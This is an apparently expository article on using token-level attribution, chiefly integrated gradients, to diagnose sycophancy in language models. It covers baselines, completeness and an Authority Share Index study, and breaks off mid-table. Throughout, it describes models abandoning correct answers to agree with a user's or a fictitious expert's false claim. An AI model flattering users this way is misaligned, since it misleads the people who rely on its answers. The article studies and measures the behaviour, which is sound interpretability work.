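# Attributing sycophantic answers in language models to individual input tokens, and what token-level attribution can and cannot show

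## Sycophantic answers and what it means to attribute them to tokens

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what a user appears to believe, even when the belief is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model's answers side with the user. Token-level attribution instead looks at a single answer and gives each token in the prompt, a word or piece of a word, a score for its contribution to that answer. How useful these scores are depends on what makes an answer sycophantic and on what "contribution" means.

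*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the behaviour with a four-option question about chemical elements. The correct answer is helium, option D, and hydrogen is option B. The model answers D when given only the question, which is the neutral prompt. It answers B when given the biased prompt, which adds the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)". An answer is sycophantic if it matches the belief stated in the biased prompt and differs from the same model's answer to the neutral prompt.

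Agreement alone does not show that the user's opinion influenced the answer, because the model might give everybody the same answer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses a looser definition, which counts a model as sycophantic whenever its answer matches the opinion in the user's profile. The political part of the test has 159 liberal and 141 conservative profiles, so a model that gave every user the liberal answer would be counted as sycophantic on 53% of the questions.

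Wrong answers that match a false claim by coincidence cause a similar problem. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026), the study that applies token attribution to sycophancy most directly, counts an answer as sycophantic when it is wrong and matches a false claim by a fictitious expert (a third-party claim, because it comes from someone other than the user). It classifies answers without using a neutral prompt. The model gets each question three times, and the expert claims a different wrong option each time. A model that ignores the expert and gets a question wrong would pick the same wrong option all three times, so one of the three answers would count as sycophantic. At 60% accuracy, such a model would have a sycophancy rate of about 13%, and even at 0% accuracy its rate could not exceed a third. The rates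 in the study range from 34% to 96%, so coincidence alone cannot explain them. But attribution works on one answer at a time, and without a neutral run nobody can tell which individual answers match the claim by coincidence.

To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, researchers usually keep only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has offered an opinion. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does this. Chen and colleagues also swap the letters of the correct option and each wrong one, then swap the texts, and they drop the question unless the model follows the correct text through every swap. This removes many lucky guesses and answers that the model has memorised as a letter. Finally, they require that at least one wrong option overtakes the correct one when the user states it. The remaining questions are useful for studying how an answer flips, but they can't show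 how often this happens, because the researchers selected questions on which the model flips.

How much the filtering matters depends on the model and the questions. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B gave way to a user's pushback on 52.3% of a set of medical diagnosis questions. Excluding questions where it had shown uncertainty beforehand lowered the rate only modestly, to 48.9%.

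Questions of taste have no correct answer to filter on, so *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) has the user state one side ("Cats are better than dogs") and, separately, the opposite side. A model that agrees with each side more than 60% of the time counts as sycophantic on that topic. If the two agreement rates differ by more than 40%, the paper treats the favored side as an opinion the model tends to give whichever side the user takes.

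Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, build the comparison into their data. (The "MoE" stands for mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token typically passes through only some of the model's sub-networks.) They define sycophancy as an answer change that the user's stated belief causes, and they write every item in four matched forms:

| | Belief stated | Belief removed |
|---|---|---|
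| **Answer agrees with the belief** | opinion in the prompt, agreeing answer | neutral question, agreeing answer |
| **Answer opposes the belief** | opinion in the prompt, opposing answer | neutral question, opposing answer |

Cells in the same row differ only in the belief, and cells in the same column differ only in the answer. Earlier work on correcting sycophancy compared agreeing and opposing answers only where the belief was present. Hassani and colleagues object that this can confuse the effect of the belief with the effect of which answer was given. They compare the model's internal states with the answers filled in. To measure behaviour, they leave the answer open and see which option the model prefers with and without the belief. Their 8,234 items come from opinion questions that Perez and colleagues released in 2023. The agreeing option appears equally often under each of the two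 answer labels, so that a tendency to choose the first label isn't mistaken for agreement.

### From tokens to an answer margin

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers, several thousand of them in models of the size Nguyen and colleagues tested. Their prompts average about 95 tokens. Successive layers move information between token positions, and at the last position the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

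For the helium question, two of these logits matter most. Write $\ell_B$ for the logit of the wrong answer that the user asserts and $\ell_D$ for the logit of the correct one. The answer margin is

$$m = \ell_B - \ell_D.$$

Because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, $m$ is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutral prompt gives B a logit of 12 and D a logit of 15. The margin is −3, and D is about twenty times as likely as B. With the opinion added, the logits become 15.5 and 14, so the margin is +1.5 and B is about four and a half times as likely as D. The opinion raises the margin by 4.5, which takes it past zero and changes the preferred letter from D to B.

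Hassani and colleagues compute the same kind of difference and call it the belief push:

$$\Delta = s(\text{belief stated}) - s(\text{belief removed}),$$

where $s$ is the logit of the agreeing option minus the logit of the opposing option. Their version needs no correct answer, so it also works on opinions. A push can be large without changing the letter. A margin that goes from −6 to −1 has moved further than the one in the example, and the model still answers D, so by the definition above the answer is not sycophantic even though the opinion had plenty of influence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore report both quantities for the open-weight models they modify (models whose weights anyone can download): the share of answers that flip, and the movement in log-odds towards the suggested answer.

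We can't tell from either number whether the model was wrong to change its answer. *BASIL* (2025) objects that a changed prompt may contain valid evidence, in which case changing the answer can be rational. A bare "I believe the answer is (B)" is weak evidence on a question that the model gets right unaided, and a claim by a named expert is slightly stronger. Shapira and colleagues propose judging an update by the support available when the model answers, whether or not the new answer is correct. As defined here, "sycophantic answer" describes only the change in the answer.

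### Stated answers, pushback and praise

Sycophancy covers more than changing answers on a multiple-choice quiz. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Of the 70 papers, 44 study models openly giving in to the user on checkable facts. The user may state an answer, as in the helium example, or only push back. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that Laban and colleagues found that a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Praise is a different form of sycophancy, in which the model tells the user "You are fantastic" whether or not the user's claim is correct.

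Results for one form of sycophancy do not carry over to another. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures giving in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social validation in advice. SycEval's overall rate of about 58% includes changes from wrong to right (which it calls progressive) as well as changes from right to wrong (regressive). According to *PARROT* (2025), most are progressive. (The review by Ye and colleagues describes "progressive" as agreement with incorrect rebuttals, which conflicts with the definition above.) The helium example and the cases that matter for the answer margin are all changes from right to wrong.

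Most attribution work uses stated answers, largely because a single answer letter gives one number to explain. Nguyen and colleagues end every prompt with "My answer is", find which of A, B, C and D has the highest probability, and attribute that letter's logit to the tokens of the prompt. Outside sycophancy, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) similarly forces a model to classify a text as "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and attributes the difference between the two logits. A paragraph of praise has no single logit to attribute, since it is spread over dozens of tokens, each with its own logit. When the user asks "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, there is no wrong letter to use in the logit margin until the model picks one.

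Forcing a model to answer with a letter is convenient, but people rarely ask for a letter. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far the support a model expresses for a claim in ordinary prose follows the user's apparent stance. Both are on a log-odds scale, and a score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, current flagship models range from roughly zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted, Claude Fable 5's score rises to 19. This scale registers a hedge that leans slightly towards the user, which a test that forces a letter may miss.

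### Three meanings of "drove"

Suppose the answer to the helium question has flipped, and someone asks which tokens drove it. The question can mean at least three things.

Attribution can measure sensitivity, meaning how fast the answer margin moves when the embedding of one token, say the B in "(B)", shifts by a tiny amount. Gradient saliency measures this. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to choose the tokens behind a correction to the model, warns that plain gradients can be unstable and can saturate, meaning that they shrink towards zero where the output has levelled off. A more basic limitation is that a slightly shifted embedding will almost never be the embedding of any real token, so no user could type the corresponding prompt.

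Attribution can also measure each token's contribution relative to a blank input. Integrated gradients does this by starting with padding or zeros in place of the prompt's embeddings, moving gradually to the real prompt, and dividing the total change in the margin among the tokens. A different choice of blank can give different scores.

Attribution can also be about replacement, meaning how the margin changes when we change the B to a C, or delete the sentence, and run the model again. Only this is directly a question about an intervention on the prompt. Comparing the neutral and biased prompts already answers it for the opinion as a whole, since the model answers helium when the sentence is removed. The comparison doesn't show which words in the sentence caused the change. The letter B might have been enough without "I believe" in front of it, which we could test by running that prompt.

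A token's sensitivity or contribution score is easily read as a measure of how the answer would change if the token were replaced. Sometimes that reading is correct. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used integrated gradients to find the words that question-answering networks relied on. Changing high-scoring words altered the networks' responses, and changing low-scoring words did not. Some of the paper's attacks were built from cases where words like "a" and "the" had scored high. But these effects had to be tested by changing the words, because they do not follow from the scores.

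The practical reasons for wanting token-level answers also mostly concern replacement. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a Harvard PhD vouches for a wrong option. A count of sycophantic answers shows that the model gives way, but not whether it does so because of the credentials or the bare assertion. The difference matters for diagnosis, because removing titles and universities from prompts will help if the credentials are responsible and do little if the assertion is. An auditor may want to check that a model's verdict rests on the question and would have been the same without the endorsement. A developer choosing a fix needs to know what to target, and Nguyen and colleagues use the highest-scoring tokens to build a correction to the model's internal states.

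Replacement only requires sending a model two prompts and comparing the replies. Botas and colleagues could test 18 models, including closed ones, because their method doesn't use a model's internals. Gradient methods need the model's weights, because they work backwards from the output through every layer to the embeddings, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. Shapira and colleagues ran their prompt comparisons on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models, but limited their gradient-based analysis to two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Integrated gradients also takes many forward and backward passes for each answer. Nguyen and colleagues give this as their reason for testing only models with 8 billion parameters, so their token scores describe small open models.

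## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

A gradient describes how one number responds to small changes in others, so a researcher must pick which number to differentiate before computing any scores. For a forced multiple-choice answer, the usual options are the logit of the letter the model chose, that letter's log probability, and the answer margin.

These give different results even on the helium question. In the invented numbers used earlier, the user's opinion raised B's logit by 3.5 and the margin by 4.5. If B and D hold nearly all the probability between them, the log-probability of B rose by about 2.85. An attribution of B's logit leaves out D's logit, so it misses the 1-point drop in D's logit that accounts for the rest of the margin's increase.

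Attributing B's logit alone also gives credit to tokens that don't affect the choice between letters. For example, the closing words "My answer is" make any answer letter more likely than a verb to come next. If these words add 5 to the logits of all four letters, they score 5 in an attribution of B's logit and zero in an attribution of the margin between B and another letter.

The log-probability measures B against the whole vocabulary. Its gradient is

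$$\nabla \log p_B = \nabla \ell_B - \sum_v p_v \nabla \ell_v,$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ and $p_v$ is that token's probability. If only B and D have any appreciable probability, the right-hand side becomes $(1-p_B)\nabla m$, which is the margin's gradient scaled down by the probability of D. At a margin of 1.5 the factor is 0.18, and at a margin of 6 it is 0.0025. These gradients rank the tokens of a single prompt in the same order as the margin's do. But they shrink as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, which makes them awkward for comparing one prompt with another.

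Nguyen and colleagues attribute the logit of the letter the model chose. A positive score therefore marks a push towards the wrong letter when the model sides with the expert, and towards the right letter when it answers correctly, so comparing the two groups of answers compares explanations of different outputs. If the margin is attributed instead, a positive score always marks a push towards the asserted answer.

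Explaining the margin is a form of contrastive attribution ("why B rather than D?"). *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this approach to language models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". An attribution of "barking" alone puts the most weight on "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing" but fits "crying" and "walking" equally well. Attributing the difference between "barking" and "crying" highlights "dog", while contrasting "barking" with "walking" highlights "stop". Yin and Neubig distinguish this from a counterfactual explanation, which looks for changes to the input that would make the model prefer the other word. We can't infer from a high contrastive score for "dog" what GPT-2 would predict if the prompt mentioned a baby.

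They tested the idea on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter, such as "teenagers" for the choice of "themselves" over "herself". Contrastive scores matched the expected word better overall, and the improvement was usually larger when that word was further from the prediction. This is encouraging for attributing answers to a user's stated beliefs, which may come dozens of tokens before the answer. However, the test assumes that models rely on the grammatically relevant words.

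For longer answers, attribution has to explain a different output. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a study of models that steer a robot or agent from images and instructions, holds the generated action sequence fixed and explains the average log-probability of its tokens. A researcher could do the same with a sycophantic paragraph, but the average would mix tokens that express agreement with tokens that only keep the sentence grammatical.

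Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, instead explain the whole distribution over next tokens, for cases where no particular word is the right one to single out. They find the direction in the model's final internal state to which the distribution is most sensitive, and score each token by how strongly it can move the state along that direction. On a two-letter contest this comes to the same thing as using the margin. If $w_B$ and $w_D$ are the vectors that turn the final state into the two logits, the matrix that defines the direction (the Fisher information matrix) reduces to

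$$p_B\,p_D\,(w_B-w_D)(w_B-w_D)^\top,$$

so the most sensitive direction is the one that trades B against D. Tokens then come out in the same order as they do when ranked by the size of the margin's gradient.

### Reducing a gradient to one score per token

Write $x_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, and suppose it contains $d$ numbers. A backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back through every layer, gives the gradient

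$$g_t = \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_t},$$

which also contains $d$ numbers. There are several ways to combine them into one score:

| Score | Formula | Has a sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L1 | $\sum_j \lvert g_{t,j}\rvert$ | no |
| Gradient norm, L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_j g_{t,j}^2}$ | no |
| Gradient times input | $\sum_j g_{t,j}\,x_{t,j}$ | yes |

In a toy example, a token has the two-dimensional embedding $x_t = (0.5, 2)$ and a gradient of $(3, -1)$. The gradient's L1 norm is 4 and its L2 norm is about 3.2, while gradient times input is $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$. The norms indicate that the token is influential but not which answer it favours. Gradient times input indicates a weak push towards the correct answer, because the contributions from the two dimensions mostly cancel.

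Liu and colleagues show that the L2 norm is proportional to the furthest that a nudge of fixed tiny length could move the output. Yin and Neubig used the L1 norm for part of their work, but left it out of a study in which people had to guess the model's choice, partly because it has no direction. The lack of direction is a serious gap for studying sycophancy, because a token that pulls the answer towards the user's letter can have the same norm as one that pulls it away.

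Both kinds of score take little compute. One backward pass is enough to score every token in the prompt, and researchers don't need to compute gradients for the model's weights. In one example on a workstation graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

Gradient times input, $g_t \cdot x_t$, also estimates how much the margin would fall if $x_t$ were set to zero. The estimate would be exact if the margin were a linear function of the embedding. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use a more general version, multiplying the gradient by the difference between the actual value and the value under a counterfactual prompt. They apply it mostly to a model's internal parts and warn that gradients can be an unreliable approximation of an intervention's effect.

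Curvature is one reason gradient times input can differ from the actual change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though moving from $x=0$ to $x=2$ changes the output by 1.

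SmoothGrad, one of the methods that *GrAInS* tries, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. This makes erratic scores more stable. It helps little on a flat stretch unless the noise is large enough to move some copies onto the slope, because copies close to $x=2$ also have zero gradients.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as the remedy. They choose a baseline input $x'$, move in a straight line from $x'$ to the real input $x$, and collect the gradient all the way along. For an output $F$, the score of token $t$ is

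$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_{t,j}-x'_{t,j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,j}}\, d\alpha .$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model receives the baseline, and at $\alpha=1$ it receives the real prompt. All the tokens move together, so at $\alpha=0.5$ every embedding is halfway between its baseline and its real value. The outer sum over $j$ adds each token's $d$ signed scores into one. In practice, we approximate the integral with the average gradient at $n$ points along the path.

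A small invented function shows what this changes. Let the answer margin be

$$F(u,q) = 4\tanh(3u) - 2q,$$

where $u$ stands for the stated belief and $q$ for the question. Each is a single number, 1 when present and 0 when absent. The function $\tanh$ rises steeply from zero and then levels off just below 1. With both present, $F(1,1) = 3.98 - 2 = 1.98$, and the model gives the wrong answer. Without the belief, $F(0,1) = -2$, and it gives the right one.

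The gradient with respect to $u$ is $12\,(1-\tanh^2(3u))$, which is 0.12 at $u=1$. The gradient with respect to $q$ is $-2$. Gradient times input therefore scores the belief at 0.12 and the question at $-2$. The belief's score badly understates the effect of removing it, and would lead a reader to conclude that the belief hardly matters. The score is small because the belief has pushed the margin onto the flat part of the curve, where a little more or less of it barely changes the margin.

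Integrated gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ gives the belief $4\tanh(3) = 3.98$ and the question $-2$. The two scores add up to 1.98, which is $F(1,1)-F(0,0)$. Four steps are enough to get this numerically, if we take the gradient at the midpoint of each quarter of the path:

| $\alpha$ | Gradient with respect to $u$ |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 10.46 |
| 0.375 | 4.14 |
| 0.625 | 1.08 |
| 0.875 | 0.25 |
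| **Average** | **3.98** |

In this function, the belief's score also equals the effect of removing the belief, because $u$ and $q$ contribute separately. When tokens interact, the score and the effect of removal can differ.

### Completeness and the other axioms

The scores in the example add up because of completeness:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{IG}_t = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 3.98 represents 3.98 points of margin, whereas a gradient norm of 3.98 can't be read that way.

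Completeness alone is a weak requirement, though. Giving the belief and the question 0.99 each would also add up to 1.98. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore ask for more:

- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. Plain gradients fail this, as the ReLU example shows.
- A feature that the output doesn't depend on gets zero.
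- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their designers built them.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sum of the scores.
- Two features that play interchangeable roles, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

The rule about weighted sums is known as linearity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates it with several models that vote on an answer, but it also covers subtraction, so a token's score for the margin is its score for B's logit minus its score for D's logit. With signed scores saved for all four letters, one can therefore compute any contrast between letters without running the model again, provided the baseline and the path were the same. The scores must be signed because norms don't subtract in this way.

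Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and every one of them gives a complete set of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. The proof doesn't cover averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, which average the results of switching the features on one at a time in every possible order. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs rise from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to the first input, while the Shapley method attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective". They favor integrated gradients mainly because the Shapley method takes more computation and runs the network on odd mixtures of input and baseline.

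### What counts as a blank prompt

Suppose we keep everything in the worked example and move only the belief's baseline, from 0 to 0.5. The belief's score falls from 3.98 to

$$4\tanh(3) - 4\tanh(1.5) = 0.36.$$

The scores still add up, now to $F(1,1)-F(0.5,0) = -1.64$, so checking completeness would not reveal the change. The 0.36 correctly measures how much a full-strength belief adds to a half-strength one, which is small because the margin was already near its ceiling at half strength. Reading it as the effect of the belief itself would be wrong by a factor of eleven.

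For images, a black picture is a fairly natural blank. Text has no obvious equivalent, and researchers have tried several.

Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They admit that these match no valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding can stand for a word with no importance. They also recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero and that the baseline carries no signal of its own. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* still uses a zero baseline in 2026.

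Padding tokens, which fill up short texts so that all texts in a batch have equal length, are another common baseline. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, replaces only the user's text with padding and keeps the prompt template. If the model has no padding token, the study uses the end-of-text token instead. The template tokens have the same embedding at both ends of the path, so they score exactly zero. Applied to sycophancy, this would split the attribution between the belief and the question and give none to the formatting.

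*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares three baselines: padding, the mask token, and the average of all the embeddings in the model's vocabulary. The study uses RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in masked words and so encountered the mask token constantly. Chat models mostly learned to predict the next token and have no similar token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that such models never learned to read zeros or padding as missing information. Its own model is a diffusion language model, which learned to treat the mask as missing information because it fills in masked tokens at any position.

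With a mask baseline, the scores sum to the effect of inserting the prompt, which *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as an exact decomposition. However, a single token's score need not equal the effect of inserting that token.

For a chat model, ordinary text may be the better baseline. Arora and colleagues integrate between two prompts, and the same approach works for a stated belief. One end is the biased prompt, and the other is the same question with the opinion replaced by neutral filler of the same number of tokens, so both ends are text that a person could have typed. If the filler has no effect of its own, the scores add up to the 4.5 points by which the opinion moved the margin in the helium example. However, every question token has the same embedding at both ends and so scores zero. This baseline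 is therefore useful for dividing the opinion's effect among its words, but not for comparing the opinion with the question. Measures that compare the two, such as the Authority Share Index, need a baseline that blanks out both.

Some researchers avoid committing to a single blank. Expected gradients, as *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes it, averages over baselines drawn from the data. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do without gradients altogether. Their score for the token at position $\mu$ is

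$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt with token }\mu\text{ unspecified})}.$$

The denominator is the average of the response's probability over every token that could stand at that position, weighted by how likely each token is given the words before and after it. For the letter in "I believe the answer is (B)", the plausible alternatives are the other letters, so the score compares the letter the user gave with those the user might have given. This comes much closer to measuring the effect of replacing the token than a comparison with zeros does. It also takes a lot of compute, since the average has one term for every token in the vocabulary.

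### Paths through text that nobody wrote

Even when the baseline and the prompt are both sensible text, the straight line between them passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any word. Halfway between "B" and padding, for example, the embedding is just the average of the two. The model still computes a margin there, and that margin enters the score with the same weight as the margin for the real prompt.

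This matters most when the steep part of the curve is close to the baseline. In the worked example, the first half of the path contributes 3.62 of the belief's 3.98 points, or 91%. If a real model's margin behaved like this, nearly all of the score would come from the model's response to embeddings that are closer to the baseline than to the actual input.

Discretised integrated gradients tries to fix this by bending the path so that each intermediate point is the embedding of a real word. UDIG, a newer variant, also follows a curved path that stays near real words. *Week 7*, a set of course notes from the interpretability group Bau Lab, reports that UDIG does better than standard integrated gradients on sentiment and question-answering tasks. Guided integrated gradients instead changes the path to avoid points where the gradient is large but uninformative.

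*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* objects to the discretised version because snapping each position to a valid value doesn't make the combination valid. The same problem arises in language, where a prompt made entirely of real words can still be gibberish. A model may respond to gibberish as unpredictably as to averaged embeddings. The jumps from word to word are also long, so a gradient taken at one end of a jump may be a poor guide to the change across it.

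Other adjustments change the model that the gradients pass through. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which uses attribution to interpret internal activations, freezes the attention weights (how much each position draws on the others) at their values on the real input. This made the scores look more plausible. But a model with frozen attention is a different function, so the scores are not guaranteed to add up to the original model's change in output. The paper also warns that its scores are usually too concentrated on the most recent token.

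### Steps, precision and software

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Recent work often uses fewer steps. Liu and colleagues used 20 points when comparing integrated gradients with their own method, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* used 10.

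| | Output explained | Baseline | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues, translation | probability of each output token | zeros, except start and end markers | 100–1,000 |
| *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* | difference between two logits | zeros | 50 |
| *Real Images, Worse Judgments* | logit of the predicted token | padding for the user's text, black image | 8 |
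| Nguyen and colleagues | logit of the predicted letter | not given with the method | not given with the method |

The accuracy of integrated gradients depends on where in each step the gradient is taken, as well as on the number of steps. The formula in the 2017 paper takes it at the far end of each step. With four steps, this formula gives the belief in the worked example a score of 2.49 rather than 3.98. With fifty steps it gives 3.86, which is still less accurate than using four midpoints.

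Completeness can catch such errors. The researcher runs two extra forward passes, one on the real prompt and one on the baseline, and compares the difference in output with the sum of the scores. With four far-end steps, the scores in the example sum to 0.49 when they should sum to 1.98, so the researcher knows to add steps. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* notes that its formula satisfies completeness, which is true of the exact integral, but a sum over eight steps satisfies it only as closely as it approximates that integral.

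The check has to come before any filtering. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* discards the scores of its own instructions and keeps those of the text it asks the model to classify, so the remaining scores need not add up to any particular value. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* converts scores to absolute values and reports each token's share of the total. In the worked example, this would give the belief 67% and the question 33%, hiding the fact that their scores have opposite signs.

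Low numerical precision can also make the sum inaccurate. Large models usually run in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, where neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a logit of 15.5 can only change in jumps of that size. Integrated gradients adds up values across thousands of dimensions and dozens of steps, each with its own rounding error. Nguyen and colleagues work in 32-bit precision and cap their prompts at 384 tokens. At that precision, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes, and each backward pass needs more memory for intermediate results. Processing several points on the path at once saves time but multiplies this additional memory.

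Most researchers use existing libraries to compute these attributions. Nguyen and colleagues, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* and the 2025 comparison of baselines all used Captum, a library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Inseq, another library, is designed for models that generate text. According to Bau Lab, it offers gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and UDIG, along with methods that delete or replace tokens, and it can attribute each generated token separately.

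Nguyen and colleagues scored 25,650 answers, which at 50 steps of integrated gradients each would take nearly 1.3 million pairs of forward and backward passes. For a prompt of 95 tokens, the average in that study, deleting tokens one at a time and rerunning the model takes 96 forward passes, including one for the full prompt, and no backward passes. That is roughly as much computation as 50 steps of integrated gradients. Deletion is usually thought to need more computation, and Yin and Neubig describe it that way, but the savings from gradients only become substantial when prompts are much longer.

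## An experiment that scores authority text against question text

Nguyen and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which part of a prompt a model relies on when it repeats an expert's wrong answer. They drew five questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that ranges from abstract algebra to professional law. They paired each of the 285 questions with three different false claims, which made 855 prompts. Five open models answered every prompt in six layouts: Qwen3-8B, the base versions of Llama-3.0-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the "Instruct" versions of both, which were further trained to follow instructions. This gave 30 combinations of model and layout, which the study calls configurations, and 25,650 answers.

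Four kinds of text make up every prompt:

- The biography introduces the expert with a name, a university or prize, and some praise. ChatGPT wrote the 15 biographies and the first author edited them.
- The claim names the wrong option, for example "The correct answer is A, as explained by renowned authority in the latest research."
- The question includes its four answer options.
- The scaffold is everything else, mainly a classroom opening and the closing words "My answer is".

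Four of the layouts have one expert, and the other two have a pair of experts who agree. The layouts also differ in the order of the blocks and in whether the opening is fixed or comes from a pool of 15 neutral classroom instructions.

### How the index works

Each token gets an integrated-gradients score for the letter the model chose. Nguyen and colleagues then assign the token to one of the four blocks by its position in the prompt. The biography and the claim together count as authority text. If $a_t$ is the score of token $t$, $A$ the authority text and $Q$ the question, the Authority Share Index is

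$$\mathrm{ASI} = \frac{\sum_{t\in A}\max(a_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in A}\max(a_t,0)+\sum_{t\in Q}\max(a_t,0)}.$$

The index uses only positive scores and excludes the scaffold. A second measure, the claim share, is the fraction of the authority text's positive attribution that falls on the claim rather than the biography.

Suppose the positive scores add up to 6 on the authority text, including 4.5 on the claim, and to 4 on the question. The ASI is 6/10 = 0.6 and the claim share is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Now suppose the negative scores add up to −5 on the authority text and −1 on the question. The net scores are then 1 and 3, and an index based on them would be 1/4 = 0.25. So the authority text can receive most of the positive attribution but only a quarter of the two blocks' net attribution towards the chosen letter.

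Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the positive-only version. The net version is unstable, because its denominator can come close to zero. If the question's negative scores in the example added up to −4.9, its net score would be −0.9 and the net index would be 1/0.1 = 10, which makes no sense as a share. The net version also separates sycophantic from resistant answers less often, reaching significance in 31 of 75 settings, against 57 of 75 for the ASI. (The 75 settings don't match the 30 configurations of the main analysis.)

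The net ratio is unstable, which is a good reason to avoid it. The ASI also separates the two kinds of answer better, but this is a weaker argument for using it, because an index can separate them without measuring how much the model relied on the authority.

The index discards negative scores, which around half of all tokens receive. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the largest negative scores fall on punctuation, function words and formatting, and words like "Harvard" and "Professor" never appear among a model's 25 most negative tokens. They therefore interpret the negative scores as structural. But because the index leaves these scores out, a total of 6 on the authority text does not correspond to 6 points of logit.

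Dropping the negative scores also makes the ASI depend on the length of the blocks, so comparing it across layouts is unsafe. If the token scores were pure noise, scattered evenly around zero, every token would contribute the same positive amount on average, and the ASI would just be the authority text's share of the tokens. With 35 authority tokens and 45 question tokens, it would be about 0.44. Doubling the authority text, as the two-expert layouts roughly do, would raise it to 0.61 without any change in the model's reliance on experts.

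Comparing answers within one layout is safer, but questions differ in length too. Some of the history questions quote a long passage, while an algebra question may take up one line. If a model gave sycophantic answers more often on short questions, those answers would have a higher ASI for that reason alone. Comparing answers to the same question could rule this out, since each model is given the question with three different claims and may accept one and reject another.

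### Higher scores in sycophantic answers

The mean ASI was higher for sycophantic answers than for resistant ones in 29 of the 30 configurations, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. A $d$ of 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

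| Model | Sycophancy rate across layouts | Layouts with a significant ASI gap | Largest $d$ for ASI | $d$ for claim share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57–77% | 6 of 6 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
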